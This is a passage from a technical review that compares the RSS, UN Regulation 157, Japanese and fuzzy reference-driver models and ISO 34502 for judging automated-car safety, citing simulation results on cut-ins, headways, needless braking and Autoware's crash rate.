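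How the other drivers rank depends on the kind of event and the definition of failure. In cut-ins, the driver based on the UN criterion crashed less often than the Japanese driver. But when failure meant a time to collision (TTC) below one second, the UN-based driver failed in 62 percent of cut-ins, compared with 13 percent for the Japanese driver. The UN criterion allows late braking by design, so the driver based on it does worse when close calls count as failures.

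The results also depend on how a tester simplifies the event. When de Gelder and Op den Camp reduced the cut-outs to constant speeds and an instant lane change, the simplified version missed nearly all the cases in which the RSS and fuzzy drivers had failed. They don't say which driver is best, and they call for more research to establish a true baseline.

### A comparison by the fuzzy model's inventors

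Mattas and colleagues, who created the fuzzy model, compared the same four driver models in simulated cut-ins. For each pair of car speeds, they tested 1,080 combinations of starting gap and the other car's sideways speed. The UN criterion and the Japanese driver gave similar boundaries between preventable and unpreventable crashes. The RSS and fuzzy drivers avoided more crashes when the other car started far ahead and moved over slowly, because they began to brake before it entered their lane. RSS did slightly better than the fuzzy driver in these cases because its settings allowed it to brake at 7.6 m/s² instead of 6 m/s².

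In one part of the grid, only the RSS driver crashed. The other car was close, much slower and drifting across gently, so a subject vehicle that kept its speed would have passed it before their paths met. The RSS driver braked, so it had not yet passed when the other car entered its path. This result is partly due to how Mattas and colleagues turned RSS into a driver model. The proper response to a cut-in requires nothing of a car that is driving straight, but they added a duty to brake if the situation remained unsafe. The RSS rule on evasive manoeuvres would require braking only where it avoids a crash.

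The RSS driver also crashed in a few high-speed runs when the leader braked much harder than the 6 m/s² assumed in the RSS settings. The fuzzy driver, set to 7 m/s², avoided every crash in that test. Mattas and colleagues acknowledge that a more cautious value would have prevented the RSS driver's crashes as well.

The models were then tested on the 99 most severe cut-ins from the motorway recordings, those in which the TTC fell to five seconds or less. The human drivers avoided a collision every time, so a good reference driver should too. A second test used 243,897 pairs of vehicles that stayed in neighbouring lanes throughout, so neither driver needed to react to the other.

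| Driver | Crashes in 99 cut-ins that people survived | Needless braking in 243,897 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| UN cut-in criterion | 14 | 0 |
| Japanese driver | 9 | 3 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 (0.3%) |
| Fuzzy driver | 0 | 15,782 (6.5%) |

In the cases that the UN criterion and the Japanese driver model got wrong, the human drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s². They saw the cut-in coming and slowed down early. This is good evidence that the two older models set too low a standard for cut-ins that develop gradually.

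The comparison is weaker evidence for the fuzzy model. Every recorded driver avoided a crash, so a model with superhuman reactions would also score zero in the first column, and that test cannot reveal a standard that is too strict. Other researchers replayed near-crash cut-ins with the UN models in place of the human drivers and found that one generally responded later than people and the other substantially earlier. The second column is the only check against excessive caution, and there the fuzzy driver braked 20 times as often as RSS. Mattas and colleagues answer that its braking was mild and resembled the spread of human braking, whereas RSS braked hard whenever it braked. That is a fair point about comfort and the traffic behind, but it shifts the comparison from how often a model brakes unnecessarily to how gently it does so, which favours their own model.

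The two studies also rank the older models differently. The UN criterion did worse than the Japanese driver model in the 99 severe cut-ins but better in the 3,620 simulations with shortened gaps, so which model appears stricter depends on the sample of cut-ins.

Raiyn (2025), in *Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics*, used Mattas and colleagues' published code to compare a new rule-based model with the same four models and a standard car-following formula, the intelligent driver model. In city driving, the average TTC was 0.37 seconds for the Japanese driver, 0.50 for the UN criterion, 3.65 for the fuzzy driver, 3.67 for RSS, 3.76 for Raiyn's model and 3.90 for the intelligent driver model. Raiyn concludes that the new model significantly reduces the risk of collision. But the paper doesn't report how many cut-ins Raiyn simulated or how many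 collisions occurred, and the new model ranks second to the intelligent driver model on the paper's own measure. The discussion also treats a low TTC as safer in some places and riskier in others. The figures are still consistent with the other two studies, which found that the UN criterion and the Japanese driver brake late.

### Which car is the most dangerous?

Safety metrics are useful for comparing vehicles only if they rank the vehicles in roughly the same order. Singh and colleagues checked this with 51 versions of their 33 metrics, applied to one vehicle following another on a straight road. They used German motorway recordings and 1,554 near-crashes and crashes staged on an American test track. The track tests involved seven unnamed vehicles, six of them on sale with driver assistance.

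Metrics that produce a number were compared by which of two recorded moments they ranked as riskier, and metrics that produce a yes or no were compared by their answers for each moment. Agreement ranges from 0, when two metrics never match, to 1, when they always do. The average over all pairs of metrics was 0.65.

Yes-or-no metrics agreed more often on the test track (0.92) than on the motorway (0.73). Singh and colleagues attribute this to the many critical events in the track data. Agreement can also be high by chance when most moments are safe. For example, two metrics that each flagged a random five percent of moments would agree about 90 percent of the time.

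The table shows the share of moments that four of the metrics classed as unsafe for five of the test vehicles.

| Measure | Car 1 | Car 4 | Car 5 | Car 6 | Car 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 6.0% | 14.2% | 30.2% | 7.5% | 28.6% |
| UN Regulation 157 | 5.7% | 4.4% | 14.2% | 1.3% | 13.2% |
| RSS, 0.75 s response | 5.7% | 6.5% | 14.8% | 2.9% | 16.4% |
| TTC under 3 s | 3.8% | 15.3% | 20.3% | 5.4% | 16.5% |
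| Collision rate (relative) | 0 | 0 | 1.99 | 0.31 | 2.87 |

RSS and the collision rate rank car 7 worst, while the other three metrics rank car 5 worst. All five agree that these two cars are worse than the rest, but they agree on little else. RSS flagged car 1, which never crashed, twice as often as car 6, which did. Car 4 looks better than car 1 under the UN rules but more than twice as bad under the fuzzy model.

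The RSS figures need some caution. Singh and colleagues tried three sets of values, two of them calibrated on human driving. For the cut-in at 100 km/h, these would require gaps of 34, 78 and 160 m. The sets that give 34 m and 78 m flagged identical shares of moments as unsafe for all five cars, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the size of the data set. The set that gives 160 m flagged the fewest moments, at most 0.9 percent, although a longer required distance should flag more. In the motorway results, that set flagged far more moments than the other metrics did, as expected.

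### What an automated car did

The simulated drivers above all follow simple rules, whereas Liu and colleagues measured a complete driving system, Autoware.Universe, in city traffic at up to 30 km/h. Behind a leader at constant speed, its shortest headway in each of the 120 runs was between 5.5 and 9.4 seconds, with a median of 8.5 seconds. They class 0.9 to 2.2 seconds as normal, taking the lower limit from German law, and anything over 3 seconds as ultra-conservative.

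At 30 km/h, 8.5 seconds is about 71 m. RSS would require 12 m with the example values, and the UN lane-keeping table 11 m. A lane of cars driving this way would carry fewer than 400 an hour. This driving would satisfy all the distance models, because they set only a minimum distance.

Cut-ins were much tighter, with the other car starting to move over less than 2 m ahead in 82 of the 108 runs. Autoware braked immediately in 98 runs and within a tenth of a second in the others, sooner than any of the reference drivers. Its average braking was about 2 m/s² in every run, whether the situation required 0.1 or 4.9 m/s². It never hit the other car, so it passed the test, even though the starting gap was usually far below the RSS distance.

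Two features of the test made this result easier to achieve. The simulator gave Autoware the exact position of every vehicle, so the reaction time doesn't include recognising a cut-in from sensor data. And only two runs required braking at more than 2 m/s², so the test hardly checked whether the car would brake harder when it had to. The test also didn't measure how often a car that reacts to the first sideways movement brakes for someone who is only drifting, which Mattas and colleagues checked with their neighbouring lanes.

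Autoware kept long headways but was not safe overall. In about 3,500 laps of continuous simulated traffic, it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Some of those crashes happened in roundabouts, where Autoware had priority and didn't slow for a car that was plainly not going to give way. It responded only once the other car was in its path.

Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla with the Full Self-Driving system on a track. It passed all ten cases, which covered only a car turning left across its path and a pedestrian stepping into the road. The study therefore has no data on the headways or cut-in responses of a car on sale.

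### Are RSS and ISO 34502 rivals?

A developer can use both RSS and ISO 34502, and a car can satisfy both. They can look like competitors because both offer a way to argue that an automated car is safe, and each has its own industrial backers (Mobileye and Intel for RSS, the Japanese manufacturers for the ISO standard).

A car can run RSS as a filter around its planner and still go through every step of ISO 34502, because the standard doesn't specify how the car decides what to do. RSS and the standard treat responsibility differently, but this doesn't create a conflict, because the evasive rule in RSS also requires a car to avoid a crash that another driver would have caused, if it can do so safely.

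RSS limits a car's own braking to b_f. If a developer set b_f at 7 m/s², the car could not brake as hard as the Japanese reference driver, who reaches 7.6 m/s², and might fail a test that this driver passes. The car would normally make up for this by reacting sooner.

The real competition is between RSS and the reference drivers, for the job of defining an avoidable crash. Mattas and colleagues distinguish four ways to regulate automated driving:

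- an overall safety target, such as a maximum number of deaths, which the manufacturer must show it has met
- a safety target over a fixed set of scenarios, weighted by how often each occurs
- performance requirements, which specify the scenarios that a system must survive
- operational requirements, which specify how it must drive

They count RSS as an operational requirement and the UN reference drivers as performance requirements. They prefer performance requirements because a rule about how to drive may force every manufacturer into the same, possibly inferior, design. Both RSS and the fuzzy model were candidates when the UN amended Regulation 157, and Mattas and colleagues report that they successfully proposed the fuzzy model. ISO 34502 was not a candidate because it leaves the developer to supply the definition of safe driving.

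Liu and colleagues raise a different objection to ISO 34502, which they count among the standards inadequate for cars that drive without a human to take over. They argue that such standards cover vehicle features and malfunctions instead of behaviour in traffic, and that they require predetermined scenarios to be tested only once, although modern driving software may respond differently each time. The first criticism fits ISO 26262 better than ISO 34502, whose traffic scenarios are about behaviour. The second is stronger. ISO 34502 allows failure-rate objectives and has an annex on random testing, but a grid of fixed cut-ins would not have exposed the fault that left Autoware stuck in a small roundabout. That fault occurred only when another car entered at one particular relative position. RSS would not have exposed it either, because standing still breaks none of its limits.

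### RSS as a measure inside a scenario test

ISO 34502 leaves the criterion open, so RSS can be used with it in three ways. It can define danger and so determine which situations to test, as in the formulas by Reimann and colleagues. It can control the simulated car used to judge whether a crash was preventable, as in the studies by Mattas and by de Gelder. Or it can be the pass mark, so that a car fails if it breaks the RSS rules, even without a collision.

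The choice of pass criterion changes the result in the example cut-in. Suppose the gap is 40 m, the other car stays at 64 km/h, and the automated car immediately brakes at 2 m/s², much as Autoware did. The speeds match after five seconds with 15 m left, a headway of 0.8 seconds. The car passes a collision test. RSS requires 28 m between two cars at that speed, so the car would fail a test that gave it five seconds to restore that distance. It would have to brake at about 4 m/s² to pass.

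The main argument for an RSS pass mark is that it catches close following, which passes a collision test as long as nothing goes wrong. It can also find faults that people would miss. In one of the 1,000 simulated runs by Hekmatnejad and colleagues, the car under test drove between two others and close to the one on its right. It broke no rule with respect to that car, but it did by steering towards the car on its left. The researchers cite such cases, which are hard for a human to detect, as a reason for their approach.

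RSS also has to match the rest of the test, including what counts as a pass. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that a test case should put the car in a situation where it will fail if it doesn't change its speed, because otherwise careless driving passes. A gap that RSS classes as dangerous doesn't guarantee this. Suppose both cars are travelling at 100 km/h and the other car cuts in 30 m ahead. RSS classes the gap as dangerous, but if the other car holds its speed, the automated car won't hit it even if it doesn't react. If only a collision counts as a failure, this case doesn't distinguish careful driving from careless driving. It becomes useful if the other car then brakes, or if the automated car has to restore the gap to pass.

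There are stronger objections to making RSS the only pass criterion. The result would depend on the chosen parameter values, and the three sets that Singh and colleagues used would give limits ranging from 34 to 160 m for the same cut-in. A test based only on responsibility would also excuse a car from crashes that a careful driver would have avoided, unless the tester also checked the evasive rule. That check requires deciding whether the car could have avoided each crash safely, which is what the reference drivers are meant to determine.

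If the manufacturer and the tester use RSS with the same values, the test can miss a wrong assumption. For example, if both assume that the car can brake at 6 m/s² but a wet road allows only 4, the car keeps its designed distance and passes the test despite the mistake. A simulation that includes the wet road and counts collisions would reveal it.

A minimum-distance rule cannot identify cars that are too cautious. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a car that always gives way at an empty junction, passing its safety tests while holding up everyone behind it. Autoware's headways would also satisfy any plausible RSS limit. Liu and colleagues graded it for excessive caution, but those grades did not affect whether it passed.
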